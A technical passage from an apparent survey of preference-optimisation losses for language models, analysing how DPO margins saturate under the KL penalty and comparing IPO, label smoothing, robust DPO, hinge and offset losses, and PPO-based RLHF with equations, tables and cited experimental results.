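A margin that looks modest can correspond to a very large change in the policy. At β = 0.1, a margin of 4 means a log-ratio gap h of 40, so the ratio of the two responses' probabilities has risen by a factor of e^40, about 2 × 10^17. Since these are probabilities of whole responses, the change at each token can be small. If both responses have 200 tokens and share the change equally, each token's log-probability moves by an average of 0.1.

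### When the KL penalty loses its hold

Azar and colleagues argue that nearly unanimous preferences undermine the KL penalty. If judges always prefer y to y′, the reward difference is infinite, so the optimal policy gives y′ zero probability, whatever the value of β.

The prompt with two equally likely responses shows how control weakens before that point. The optimal probability of A is σ(logit(p)/β). Even with a very strong penalty, β = 10, the result depends heavily on how close p is to 1:

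| Judges who prefer A | Reward difference | Optimal probability of A |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1.39 | 0.53 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 0.61 |
| 99.9999% | 13.8 | 0.80 |
| 100% | infinite | 1 |

The penalty for always answering A is only 6.9, and no finite penalty can offset an infinite reward difference.

A small sample of labels is often unanimous even when people's preferences are not. If 80% of people prefer y_w, three independent labels all favour the same response 52% of the time, five do so 33% of the time, and ten 11% of the time. With one label per pair, as in most preference data, the observed frequency is always 0 or 1. In this example, one label in five favours the response that most people like less, so a model that fitted every pair separately would push the margin towards infinity in the wrong direction for a fifth of such pairs.

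Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024) prove a formal version of this in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, assuming that no response appears in more than one pair and that the policy has a separate parameter for each response. Under these assumptions, for any positive β, the loss approaches its lower limit only as the gap h for every pair goes to infinity. The probability of every rejected response must then go to zero, but the preferred responses only need to keep a probability above zero, so likelihood displacement is still possible. They add that β can limit the speed of training but cannot change this outcome.

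Where training eventually leads may be a poor guide to the result of a run of ordinary length. If we restore the factor of β² in the equation for a single pair and train for a million units of time, the gap h reaches 92 with β = 0.1 and 14 with β = 1. Both gaps would keep growing forever, but after equal training the larger β has kept the policy much closer to the reference.

Rafailov and colleagues trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using seven values of β. The final KL divergence clearly depended on β. Training with Azar and colleagues' alternative loss generally ended at a lower divergence than training with DPO for the same constraint, so their diagnosis has some practical support. Their stronger claim, that β makes no difference when labels are deterministic, is true only in the limit.

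### Do explicit reward models escape?

Reward models use the same loss on the same labels, so their scores should diverge too. Azar and colleagues suggest that RLHF avoids the problem because reward models underfit. Infinite reward differences would minimise the loss, but regularisation keeps the learned differences finite, which in turn regularises the policy. They argue that DPO loses this regularisation because it has no separate reward model.

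The loss itself cannot explain why RLHF would end closer to the reference policy than DPO. *Margin Matching Preference Optimization* (2024) notes that the problem of an infinite target "applies to reward modeling as well". If the reward model gives two responses a reward difference of 4 and β is 0.1, the optimal RLHF policy has a log-ratio gap of 40, the same as DPO with a margin of 4 at the same β. RLHF ends closer to the reference policy only if its reward model stops at smaller differences or its reinforcement learning stops short of the optimum.

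Reward models do overfit in practice. *HAF-RM* (2024) describes reward models trained with the usual loss plus a second loss on the model's behaviour as a policy. Training was slow with the reward loss alone. Adding even a small share of the second loss brought the reward loss down to the same value in a fraction of the time, but it also sped up overfitting and made early stopping necessary. This suggests that underfitting depends more on when training ends than on anything inherent in a reward model.

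*Iterative Data Smoothing* (2024) addresses overfitting in reward models by gradually replacing the hard labels during training with soft ones based on the model's predictions. According to its analysis, the rewards converge to the true values for responses with enough observations, provided the labels and rewards change at very different rates.

Capping the reward model's output would prevent divergence. If scores must lie between −2 and 2, no difference can exceed 4 and no predicted preference can exceed 98.2%. χPO applies a similar cap without a reward model by clipping the margin. But a cap does not reveal how widely a preference is held. With one label per pair and no shared features, a preference held by 60% of people would reach the cap just as one held by 99% would.

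Fisch and colleagues argue that any reward model with finite outputs adds some regularisation. This is true of each output, but finite outputs can still be arbitrarily large, and a DPO policy also has finite log-ratios at every step of training. More importantly, RLHF lets developers stop training the reward model early, then train the policy for as long as they like towards an optimum that is now finite and depends on β. In DPO, the choice of when to stop training determines both the learned preference and the final policy.

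Fisch and colleagues tested this idea without reinforcement learning. They trained a reward model on the preference data, then trained a policy on the same pairs so that each margin matched the reward model's score difference. This method, called distillation, gives every pair a finite target. They used the small language model PaLM-2-XS and 30,000 pairs of summaries, and varied the share of pairs in which the longer summary was preferred from 20% to 80%. They used a separate reward model to label the pairs and score the results.

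Distillation beat DPO when longer summaries were preferred in at most half the pairs or in more than 60%. On Anthropic's helpfulness data, where the researchers introduced no bias, the two methods performed about equally well. The distilled model won 65.6% of comparisons with the starting model, and the DPO model won 64.2%. In direct comparisons between the distilled and DPO models, each won 48.2%.

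These results support a modest version of Azar and colleagues' explanation. An explicit reward can protect a policy from the quirks of its preference data, but the tie on the helpfulness data suggests that diverging margins did little harm there. The reward models in the summarisation test trained for 3,000 steps of 64 pairs, or more than six passes over the data, so a short training run was not what protected them.

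### Stopping early and sharing parameters

In practice, DPO training ends long before the margins become infinite. Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, models this by assuming that a pair stops moving once the slope of the loss with respect to h falls below a small tolerance ε. That slope has size βσ(−βh), and setting it equal to ε gives

h = (1/β) log(β/ε − 1)

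The formula applies when β is greater than 2ε. If β is smaller, the slope is below the tolerance from the start and the policy barely moves. The gap is largest when β is about 4.6ε. With ε at 0.0006, close to the value Kruzhilov estimated, the formula gives these gaps:

| β | Log-ratio gap h | Margin m |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.002 | 424 | 0.85 |
| 0.01 | 275 | 2.8 |
| 0.1 | 51 | 5.1 |

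Here, a smaller β lets the policy move further, as expected, but only down to a point. Kruzhilov found the same pattern when training Qwen3-4B on HelpSteer3, a preference dataset, with plain gradient descent at a fixed learning rate. The final KL divergence was 0.54 per token at β = 0.01 and 0.83 at β = 0.002, but at much smaller values of β the policy stayed close to the reference. At the first step, the gradient was proportional to β to within about 2% over a twentyfold range of β. Optimisers such as AdamW, which rescale each step, partly hide this effect.

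The same analysis shows why a developer cannot judge saturation from the loss alone. A loss of 0.127 means a margin of 2, which is a gap of 20 if β is 0.1 and a gap of 200 if β is 0.01. Kruzhilov reports runs whose loss curves were almost identical but whose KL divergences differed several-fold.

Early stopping limits the margins but cannot set each one to its correct value. Suppose 60% of people prefer the first response in one pair and 99% in another, and each pair has one label favouring that response. Other things being equal, the two margins grow at the same speed, so they are equal when training stops, although the correct values are 0.4 and 4.6. Fisch and colleagues also describe how likelihood displacement is worst when the two responses are similar, and how stopping early enough to protect such pairs leaves pairs with more distinct responses underfitted.

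Sharing parameters across pairs can keep the margins finite, because labels on different pairs can then offset one another. Suppose 1,000 pairs, each labelled once, differ only in politeness, and 80% of the labels favour the polite response. A model with a single parameter for politeness settles at a margin of logit(0.8), or about 1.39, just as if one pair had all 1,000 labels. With a separate parameter for every pair, the margins would grow without limit, 800 towards the polite response and 200 towards the other. Sun and colleagues' convergence result for reward models relies on this kind of sharing.

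A large language model has enough parameters both to learn that judges like politeness and to memorise individual pairs. It matters which happens first, but Rafailov and colleagues' summarisation experiments suggest that memorised labels are not the only danger. For 6.9-billion-parameter models with a weak KL constraint, win rates peaked after about a quarter of the first pass through the data, then fell as the KL divergence kept rising. At that stage most pairs had not been used and none had been used twice, so repeated fitting of single labels cannot explain the decline.

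Shared features are a more plausible explanation, since a model can rely too heavily on a common pattern without memorising anything. Rafailov and colleagues found that length explained more of the variation in implicit rewards for their 1-billion-parameter model than for the larger ones. Sharing features across pairs keeps the margins finite when labels conflict, but it also lets a crude feature such as length influence every pair.

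### How far training saturates

*Gradient-Gated DPO* (May 2026) includes one of the most direct measurements of saturation. It averages βσ(−m) over held-out pairs and tracks that average over the first 4,500 training examples, for four models on Anthropic's HH data and on UltraFeedback. The table shows how much the average fell with ordinary DPO and with two versions of the paper's own method.

| Model | Dataset | DPO | Gate on average probability | Gate on least likely tokens |
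|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | HH | 43.5% | 24.8% | 25.6% |
| Qwen-0.5B | HH | 46.9% | 23.7% | 24.0% |
| Qwen1.5-7B | HH | 16.2% | 6.4% | 5.3% |
| LLaMA-7B | HH | 3.7% | 3.0% | 2.8% |
| Pythia-410M | UltraFeedback | 63.0% | 55.0% | 52.7% |
| Qwen-0.5B | UltraFeedback | 67.6% | 58.2% | 54.3% |
| Qwen1.5-7B | UltraFeedback | 21.2% | 19.4% | 16.0% |
| LLaMA-7B | UltraFeedback | 5.0% | 6.5% | 14.3% |

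Under DPO, the two small models saturated far more than the two large ones. Size doesn't fully explain the differences, because the weight fell about four times as much for Qwen1.5-7B as for LLaMA-7B. If the weight started at 0.5, the largest fall, 67.6%, brought it to 0.16. That would correspond to a margin of 1.6 if every pair had the same margin. Under the same assumptions, the margin for LLaMA-7B on HH would be only 0.07.

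An average weight can hide the fact that some pairs have saturated. A fall of 43.5% leaves an average weight of 0.28, which could mean that every pair has a margin of about 0.9, or that half the pairs have reached a margin of 4 while the other half have margins slightly below zero. Only the full distribution of margins would distinguish these cases.

The gating method is meant to stop DPO from suppressing rejected responses that are already very unlikely. It multiplies the rejected response's log-ratio by a factor between 0 and 1, which shrinks as that response becomes less likely. This reduces the push against the rejected response and makes the margin smaller, so the weight stays higher and the preferred response still gets a useful push.

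The slower decline in the table follows partly from this definition. Suppose the log-ratios are −10 for the preferred response and −30 for the rejected one, with β at 0.1. The ordinary margin is 2 and the weight is 0.12. With a gating factor of 0.2, the margin becomes −0.4 and the weight 0.60, although the policy is the same. The changes in probability are better evidence than the slower decline that gating affects what the model learns. On HH, DPO lowered the log-probability of Pythia-410M's preferred responses by 11.9, while the two gated versions raised it by 1.2 and 1.3. Language-model judges also preferred the gated models' answers in all 32 comparisons of models and methods, with win rates of 52.0% to 68.7%, though the comparisons used only 30 prompts.

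Qu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *LSC-DPO*, also found mild saturation on average. In a DPO run, the mean curvature fell from 0.250 in the first 83 steps to 0.237 over the rest of training. If all pairs had the same margin, a curvature of 0.237 would correspond to a margin of 0.46 and a weight of 0.39. In experiments on Llama3-8B with fixed values of β, the weight fell faster when β was larger.

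Their measurements also show that a smaller weight need not mean smaller updates. Over the same two periods, the average length of the full gradient rose from 29.9 to 90.3. Since the weight fell, the bracket in the gradient formula must have grown, or the gradients of different pairs must have begun to reinforce one another. The margin can then grow faster than log t.

Qu and colleagues regard the fading weight as a problem. They adjust β during training to keep the average margin near a target of 0.4, where the weight is 0.40, and lower β when the margin rises above the target. On AlpacaEval 2, their method had a length-corrected win rate of 22.7% for Llama3-8B, compared with 19.2% for DPO. For Qwen3-8B, the rates were 22.1% and 17.2%. Changing β on a fixed schedule gave at most 20.3% for Llama3-8B.

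This method keeps the learning signal strong by weakening the KL penalty. To hold the margin at 0.4, β must be 0.01 when the average gap is 40 and 0.001 when it is 400. The slowdown that normally restrains the policy largely disappears, and the method no longer optimises for any β chosen in advance. Part of the gain may come from a lower β. Ordinary DPO did best at the lowest fixed β tested, scoring 19.2% at 0.01, 10.4% at 0.05 and 8.7% at 0.1, and the paper reports no result for a fixed β below 0.01.

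## Losses that keep the learned preference finite

On a pair with a single label, the log-sigmoid loss keeps falling as the log-ratio gap grows, so DPO widens the gap for as long as training lasts. Other losses stop widening it at a finite value. With β at 0.1, that value is 5 for identity preference optimisation (IPO), 10 for a hinge loss, and 22 for DPO with 10% label smoothing. Some variants of DPO look similar to these losses but keep widening the gap indefinitely.

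### Maximising the chance of winning

Because Azar and colleagues blame the unbounded log-odds in ΨPO for DPO's overfitting, they set Ψ(p) = p for IPO, which cannot exceed 1. The value of a response is then its chance of beating a rival drawn from the comparison policy μ:

g(y) = Σ_y′ μ(y′) p(y ≻ y′) = p(y ≻ μ)

The best policy is again proportional to π_ref(y) exp(g(y)/β). Dividing its probabilities for two responses removes the partition function, and taking logarithms gives one linear equation for each pair:

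h(y, y′) = [ p(y ≻ μ) − p(y′ ≻ μ) ] / β

Both win rates lie between 0 and 1, so no gap can exceed 1/β, however lopsided the preferences. The solution also has an explicit formula. DPO's optimum generally has no such formula, as *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) notes, and only satisfies an implicit condition.

Suppose μ and the reference policy each give A and B probability 1/2, and a proportion p of judges prefer A to B. When A is compared with a response drawn from μ, that response is also A half the time, and A wins half of those comparisons. Its win rate is therefore 1/4 + p/2, and B's is 1/4 + (1 − p)/2. The win rates differ by p − 1/2, so the optimal policy's log-probabilities for A and B differ by (p − 1/2)/β.

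| Judges who prefer A | DPO gap, β = 0.1 | IPO gap, β = 0.1 | Probability of A under DPO, β = 10 | Probability of A under IPO, β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 13.9 | 3.0 | 0.53 | 0.507 |
| 99% | 46.0 | 4.9 | 0.61 | 0.512 |
| 100% | infinite | 5.0 | 1 | 0.512 |

Under IPO, a strong penalty keeps the policy near the reference even when the judges are unanimous.

### A squared loss that needs only labels

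To find this policy by training, Azar and colleagues square the error in each equation and average over pairs drawn from μ. The best policy has zero loss. Their Theorem 2 proves that this is the only minimum, local or global, provided μ and π_ref give positive probability to the same responses and the policy can be any distribution over those responses. If the policy is a softmax over response scores s(y), the loss is quadratic in the scores. It curves upwards in every direction except the one that adds the same constant to every score, which leaves the policy unchanged.

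IPO limits the gap between the two responses in a pair. But like DPO, it learns nothing about responses missing from the data, so it doesn't prevent both responses from becoming less likely.

The true win rates are unknown, so the practical version replaces their difference with a label I, which is 1 if the judge chose y and 0 if the judge chose y′. Proposition 3 shows that the two losses differ only by a constant, even though the label's average need not equal the difference in win rates. In the example with p = 0.8, the label for A against B averages 0.8, but the difference in win rates is 0.3.

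To see why, let ℓ(y) = log(π(y)/π_ref(y)), so that h = ℓ(y) − ℓ(y′). Expanding the squares leaves only one term that could differ between the two losses, the average of h times its target. With labels, this average has two parts:

- Averaging ℓ(y)I over rivals y′ gives ℓ(y) p(y ≻ μ).
- Averaging ℓ(y′)I over y gives ℓ(y′)[1 − p(y′ ≻ μ)], because I = 1 means that y′ lost.

If we subtract the second average from the first and rename y′ as y, we get the average of ℓ(y)[2p(y ≻ μ) − 1]. The true win rates give the same result, because a response drawn from μ beats another response drawn from μ half the time on average.

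The proof requires y and y′ to be independent draws from the same policy. A dataset that takes its preferred responses from a strong model and its rejected ones from a weak model violates this condition, so IPO's labels can no longer substitute for win rates against μ.

Each recorded comparison enters the loss twice, once in each order. In the recorded order the gap is h and its target is 1/β, while in the reverse order the gap is −h and its target is 0. The average of (h − 1/β)² and h² equals, up to a constant,

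( h − 1/(2β) )²

This is the IPO loss. Multiplying out the square shows how it differs from DPO. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (Calandriello, Guo and colleagues, 2024) uses the equivalent form −h + βh². The first term pushes the gap h up with constant force, like the unweighted loss that made Rafailov and colleagues' model degenerate. The second term pushes it back down with a force that grows with the gap, and the two forces balance at h = 1/(2β).

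When pairs share responses, they may not all be able to reach this target. Suppose the data contain one preference each for a over b, b over c and a over c. The gap between a and c must equal the sum of the gaps between a and b and between b and c, so the best fit makes the two smaller gaps 1/(3β) each and the gap between a and c 2/(3β). If μ is uniform over the three responses, the win rates of a, b and c are 5/6, 1/2 and 1/6, and the fitted gaps equal the differences between these win rates divided by β.

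### Experiments with three and four responses

Azar and colleagues trained DPO and IPO on these three comparisons. The policy had one adjustable score per response, and each run took 18,000 steps with the Adam optimiser, a learning rate of 0.01 and batches of nine pairs. They repeated every setting ten times. The DPO policy ended up always choosing a, whatever the value of β. The IPO policy stayed close to the reference policy when β was large. With a uniform reference, the formula gives IPO's best policy as (0.45, 0.32, 0.23) at β = 1 and (0.96, 0.03, 0.00) at β = 0.1.

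Azar and colleagues also tested a response that never wins. They report that DPO drove its probability to zero at every β, while under IPO the drop depended on β. They consider this the more common danger, since a small dataset contains many responses that appear once and lose. The dataset printed in the paper must be a misprint, because it contains only the comparisons a over b and b over a, which would leave both methods at the reference policy. With a third comparison, a over c, DPO would send c's probability to zero, as they describe, while IPO with β = 1 would lower it from 0.33 to 0.23.

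In the four-response example with a cycle, DPO chose response 1 and IPO chose response 4 at β = 0.1. IPO's formula gives response 4 a probability of 0.78 at β = 0.1 and 0.30 at β = 1.

These experiments run for so long on so few parameters that they come close to the mathematical limit. Azar and colleagues leave tests on language models to future work.

### Treating a label as 90% certain

Label smoothing keeps the log-sigmoid loss and changes the label. Eric Mitchell, a co-author of the DPO paper, proposed it for DPO in 2023 under the name conservative DPO. If a label is wrong with probability ε, the loss is

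−(1 − ε) log σ(m) − ε log σ(−m)

This is cross-entropy against a label of 1 − ε. The gradient weight becomes σ(−m) − ε, which is zero when the predicted preference σ(m) equals 1 − ε. With ε = 0.1, the margin stops growing at log 9, or about 2.2. The corresponding gap is 22 if β is 0.1 and 220 if β is 0.01. Above that margin the weight is negative, so training reduces the gap, but the weight's magnitude never exceeds ε.

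Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024) object in *Provably Robust DPO* that smoothing is a biased correction for noise. Suppose 80% of people prefer A, and 10% of labels are flipped at random. A is then labelled as preferred in 74% of comparisons, so plain DPO would settle at a margin of 1.05, below the true log-odds of 1.39. The flips have already moved the preference towards even, and smoothing with ε = 0.1 moves it further, to a target of 69% and a margin of 0.81.

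Their own loss, robust DPO, subtracts the reversed label where smoothing adds it:

[ −(1 − ε) log σ(m) + ε log σ(−m) ] / (1 − 2ε)

Averaged over random flips, this loss equals the DPO loss on clean labels, so in the example the margin settles at the correct 1.39. But robust DPO does not keep the learned preference finite when a pair has only one label. The gradient weight is σ(−m) + ε/(1 − 2ε), which never falls below 0.125 when ε is 0.1, so the margin on such a pair keeps growing, and it grows faster than in plain DPO.

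Christiano and colleagues' older loss, which allows for random answers, also finds the correct margin in the example. Chowdhury and colleagues call this kind of loss biased because its value differs from that of the clean DPO loss, but it is still minimised at the correct margin.

"Provably Robust DPO: Aligning Language Models with Noisy Feedback" includes a proof that, for policies whose scores are linear in fixed features, robust DPO needs about 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many comparisons as DPO needs with clean labels, where ε is the fraction of labels that are flipped. That factor is 1.6 when ε is 10% and 25 when ε is 40%.

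### A test with 40% of labels flipped

Chowdhury and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 Large to write positive film reviews. They used 10,000 pairs labelled by a sentiment classifier and flipped 40% of the labels at random. The table shows the classifier's average score for the trained models' reviews after 1,000 steps.

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| DPO, clean labels | 0.99 |
| Robust DPO | 0.99 |
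| Hinge loss | 0.90 |
| DPO | 0.88 |
| DPO with label smoothing | 0.83 |
| IPO | 0.82 |

The two methods that do worst, IPO and smoothing, both keep the gap finite, and they probably did worst because they hardly moved the policy. The clean labels were deterministic, so after the flips 60% of labels favoured the better review. For a single pair with many such labels, plain DPO would settle at a margin of 0.41, IPO at 0.10, and smoothing with ε = 0.4 at 0.08, while robust DPO's margin would grow without limit. If all methods used the same β, a lower β for IPO and smoothing might have closed much of the difference.

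The noise rate in Anthropic's dialogue data is unknown, so the researchers tried four values of ε for robust DPO and found that 0.1 worked best. With Llama-2-7B, robust DPO raised the win rate against the dataset's preferred responses by 51.2% over the starting model, compared with 45.8% for DPO and 39.2% for smoothing.

Both corrections depend on an assumed ε. *ROPO* (2024) cites studies that put preference noise at 20 to 40%, but it counts both mistakes and ambiguous preferences as noise. If 80% of judges prefer A, the rest prefer B, and a developer sets ε to 0.2, robust DPO treats the labels favouring B as mistakes and sends the margin to infinity. Both methods also assume that every pair has the same error rate, although people make more mistakes on some comparisons than on others.

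### Hinges and offsets

The hinge loss comes from SLiC-HF (sequence likelihood calibration with human feedback, 2023). In the version that uses a reference policy, the loss on a pair with margin m is max(0, 1 − m). Its gradient with respect to m is constant until the margin reaches 1, which is a gap of 10 at β = 0.1, and zero after that. The loss doesn't penalise margins above 1, so training on other pairs can still raise this pair's margin further.

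The threshold of 1 is essential because without it the loss would be max(0, −m), which is already zero at the start of training, when the policy equals the reference. Cho points out in *Continued musing on DPO* that such a loss would teach the model almost nothing. Ordinary DPO avoids this because its gradient weight starts at 0.5, though Cho suggests it has nearly the same problem.

With the hinge loss, the size of a majority does not affect the optimal margin. The average loss is lowest at a margin of 1 whether 51% or 99% of judges prefer A. IPO and the log-sigmoid loss both give the larger majority a larger margin.

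Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset*, subtract an offset Δ inside the sigmoid, which gives the loss −log σ(m − Δ). This loss keeps falling as m rises past Δ, so the offset does not set a similar threshold. Δ increases with the difference between the two responses' quality scores, which may come from people or from a classifier. They derive the loss by adding Gumbel noise to each implicit reward, so that σ(m − Δ) is the probability that the preferred response's noisy reward is higher by more than Δ.

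With the offset Δ, the gradient weight becomes σ(Δ − m), which only shifts the DPO curve to the right. The weight is 0.5 at m = Δ and keeps falling as m grows, but never reaches zero. Pairs with larger offsets therefore keep a large weight until m is higher, but no hard-labelled pair gets a finite target for m.

Offsets can still help. Amini and colleagues compared DPO with an offset version on film-review sentiment, using datasets of 5,000, 7,500 and 10,000 pairs. Of the models that no other model beat on both reward and KL divergence, 100%, 66% and 100% respectively came from the offset version, and the rest came from DPO. However, the offset version also used information about how much better each preferred review was, which DPO did not.

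### One family of losses

In *Generalized Preference Optimization*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) place these methods in one family. They take a loss f for yes-or-no classification, apply it to the margin m, and require that it slope downwards at m = 0 so that training starts in the right direction. The table compares the push that each loss gives to a pair with one label, where the push is minus the slope of the loss. A negative push reduces the gap.

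| Loss | Formula | Push at m = 0 | Push at m = 2 | Push at m = 4 | Gap where the push ends, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | −log σ(m) | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.02 | none |
| Exponential | e^(−m) | 1.00 | 0.14 | 0.02 | none |
| Offset, Δ = 1 | −log σ(m − 1) | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.05 | none |
| Robust DPO, ε = 0.1 | given above | 0.63 | 0.24 | 0.14 | none |
| Smoothing, ε = 0.1 | given above | 0.40 | 0.02 | −0.08 | 22 |
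| Hinge | max(0, 1 − m) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Truncated quadratic | max(0, 1 − m)² | 2 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| IPO | (m − 1/2)² | 1 | −3 | −7 | 5 |

Tang and colleagues write IPO as (m − 1)², so a β of 0.2 in their formula matches a β of 0.1 here. A developer who copies β from one paper to another can therefore double or halve the target by accident.

Near m = 0, every smooth loss in the table is approximately a linear term that pushes m up plus a quadratic term that limits it. The ratio of curvature to slope at m = 0 measures how strongly the loss restrains the policy. This ratio is 1/2 for DPO and 2 for IPO, so with weak preferences and the same β, DPO's gap is four times as large. If 55% of judges prefer A and β is 0.1, the gap is 2.0 for DPO and 0.5 for IPO.

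Even a loss that stops widening the gap at a finite value controls it only on the recorded pairs. Tang and colleagues show that the gradient of the KL divergence equals, up to a constant factor, the average gradient of the squared gap over the policy's own responses, whereas IPO limits the gap using responses from the dataset. In their summarisation runs, the KL divergence and the squared gap on the dataset moved together while the policy stayed near the reference, but less closely once it had moved far away.

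They also compared six losses on summarisation over a range of β, with an 11-billion-parameter preference model as the judge. All six reached a similar best win rate at a similar KL divergence. The two quadratic losses did best with β near 1 and most of the others with β near 10, which is consistent with the quadratic losses limiting the learned preference more strongly.

### What a finite target costs

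*Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) describes IPO as RLHF in which the reward is a response's probability of beating one from the reference policy. Applying the sigmoid to a difference in this reward no longer gives the probability that a judge prefers one response to the other. If all judges prefer A to B, for example, the IPO margin is 0.5, which corresponds to a 62% preference under a Bradley–Terry model.

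The win rate is also a Borda count, so the ranking can change with the mix of alternatives, as it can under DPO when preferences don't fit Bradley–Terry.

IPO gives every label the same target. *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) argues that this amplifies the signal from pairs whose true reward difference is below 1/2 and dampens it for clearer pairs. IPO does dampen the signal from clearer pairs, but the amplification comes from having only one label per pair. With many labels on one pair and a 60% majority, IPO's margin would be 0.1, well below the Bradley–Terry value of 0.41.

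A more serious drawback is that IPO pulls back pairs that overshoot its target margin. If training on other examples has separated a polite answer from an abusive one by a margin of 4, IPO pulls that pair back seven times as hard as it pushed at the start, although the ranking is right. IPO also gives a mislabelled pair at a margin of −4 a push of 9, where DPO would give it 0.98. Smoothing limits both effects, because its push always lies between −ε and 1 − ε.

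### Results on language models

Calandriello and colleagues trained a 770-million-parameter model to summarise news articles. The policy generated new pairs throughout training, and a separate preference model scored them. With β tuned for each method, a language-model judge preferred IPO's summaries to DPO's 60.8% of the time, and to those of the hinge loss equally often. When new pairs come from the current policy, IPO has the same solution as Nash learning from human feedback, which is a policy that no other policy beats once the KL penalty is included. Saturation probably doesn't explain IPO's advantage, because the preference model supplied probabilities instead of hard labels, and with those the log-sigmoid loss also has a finite minimum.

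On fixed datasets, the advantage mostly disappears. Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025), in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, compared DPO, IPO and six other methods on chat and summarisation, mainly with Llama models of 3 and 8 billion parameters. After trying at least six values of β and four learning rates for each method, they found that every method performed about as well as DPO or worse. Losses that compare the two responses in a pair, such as DPO and IPO, tended to beat losses that score each response separately.

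In *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, Li (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model with DPO and 19 variants, including IPO, a hinge loss, conservative DPO and robust DPO. Li ran each method five times on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. No variant was significantly better than DPO after correction for the number of comparisons.

The test could have missed moderate differences. DPO's accuracy averaged 49.8% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points between runs, and even a variant that scored 4.1 points higher did not reach significance. Li's separate comparison across model sizes gave more varied results:

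| Model size | DPO accuracy | IPO accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 34.0% | 34.5% |
| 1.5 billion | 49.1% | 52.2% |
| 7 billion | 83.9% | 81.4% |

At 1.5 billion parameters, IPO led by several times the spread between runs, but at 7 billion DPO was ahead. All methods used a β of 0.1, which keeps the policy much closer to the reference model under IPO than under DPO, so the table compares the losses at one shared setting rather than at each one's best. Mathematics is also a poor test of a finite target, because a correct answer is always better than a wrong one.

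## Measured differences between DPO and two-stage RLHF

DPO and RLHF usually produce different policies in experiments, so either their optima differ or at least one method doesn't reach its optimum. The first results favoured DPO, while most later ones favour methods that generate new responses during training.

### DPO's first results

In 2023, Rafailov and colleagues compared the methods on a task where they knew the reward. They trained GPT-2 Large to continue film reviews in a positive tone, and a sentiment classifier supplied both the reward and the preference labels. They made 22 training runs with DPO, PPO and simpler methods, varying how far each let the policy move from the reference policy. After every 100 training steps, they measured the policy's average reward and its KL divergence from the reference policy. DPO had the highest reward at every divergence, even compared with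 PPO trained on the classifier's scores instead of a learned reward.

This result is evidence about optimisation and does not test the derivation. π* maximises the RLHF objective, so no policy with the same KL divergence can have a higher average reward. PPO with the true reward optimises the same objective, so if DPO did better at the same divergence, PPO must have stopped short of the optimum, as it did in Ziegler and colleagues' 2019 tests. The higher-scoring review won every comparison, so DPO did well even though its assumption that the labels follow a Bradley–Terry model of the classifier's scores was false.

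In a test on summarising Reddit posts, DPO and PPO started from the same fine-tuned GPT-J model, and GPT-4 compared their summaries with ones written by people. DPO won about 61% of its comparisons and PPO 57%, each at its best sampling temperature (a setting that controls how randomly the model picks tokens). At high temperatures PPO fell to the level of the base GPT-J model, while DPO's win rate fell much less. The same two models then summarised news articles, which neither had trained on, and DPO won 36% of its comparisons with human-written summaries, while PPO won 26%.

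The summarisation results depend on the judge and the judge's instructions. People preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's 58% of the time. GPT-4 preferred them 47% of the time when asked only about the important content, and 54% when also asked which summary was more concise. The dialogue experiment had no adequate PPO baseline, because the public PPO model that the researchers tried did no better than an untuned one.

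### What tuning does for PPO

Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, found the opposite on dialogue, safety and programming. Their programming results also depended heavily on how PPO was set up. The table gives the percentage of APPS benchmark problems that CodeLlama-34B solved within five attempts. Each PPO row adds one change to the row above.

| Training | Introductory | Interview | Competition |
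|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 38.6 | 10.1 | 3.9 |
| DPO on the model's own programs | 34.2 | 9.3 | 3.7 |
| PPO, batches of 64 | 18.0 | 2.4 | 1.1 |
| + rescaled learning signal | 38.1 | 11.4 | 4.6 |
| + larger batches | 42.3 | 14.6 | 7.5 |
| + moving reference policy | 44.4 | 18.0 | 9.1 |

DPO would have easily beaten the first PPO configuration, but the last one beats DPO by a wide margin. Differences in tuning effort can therefore determine which method performs better, and may also explain some of DPO's lead in 2023.

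The last change lets the reference policy slowly follow the policy being trained, so PPO no longer optimises the objective from which DPO was derived. But PPO was already ahead without this change. Both methods learned from the results of running the programs, so this experiment bears on optimisation and the choice of training data, not on whether a learned reward helps.

On CodeContests, a harder benchmark, the fine-tuned model solved 15.2% of the problems, and PPO raised this to 22.4%. When the same model was trained with DPO on correct and incorrect programs from the dataset, it solved none and wrote a lot of meaningless code. Using the model's own programs instead raised DPO's result to only 3.2%. DPO may have failed partly because programs from a dataset can be very unlike what the model would write, and likelihood displacement may also have contributed.

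DPO's results in the safety experiment also depended on where the data came from. Llama-2-7B, fine-tuned on general instructions, gave safe answers 41.6% of the time. DPO on a safety dataset raised this to 55.4%, and PPO raised it to 99.5%. DPO reached 71.8% when the model was first fine-tuned on the dataset's safe responses, and 99.9% after four rounds on newly generated responses labelled by a reward model. The derivation assumes that comparisons cover every response the policy might give, and these changes made the data more similar to the policy's own responses.

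PPO's lead in helpfulness is harder to interpret. In the main comparison, PPO scored 1.69 and DPO scored −2.86, but that DPO model had trained without any pairs of two safe responses, the only pairs whose labels depended on helpfulness. When the researchers kept those pairs and removed only the pairs of two unsafe responses, DPO scored 2.46, but only 80.8% of its answers were safe. PPO from the same safety-tuned starting point scored 4.47, and 99.6% of its answers were safe.

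### The same pairs for both methods

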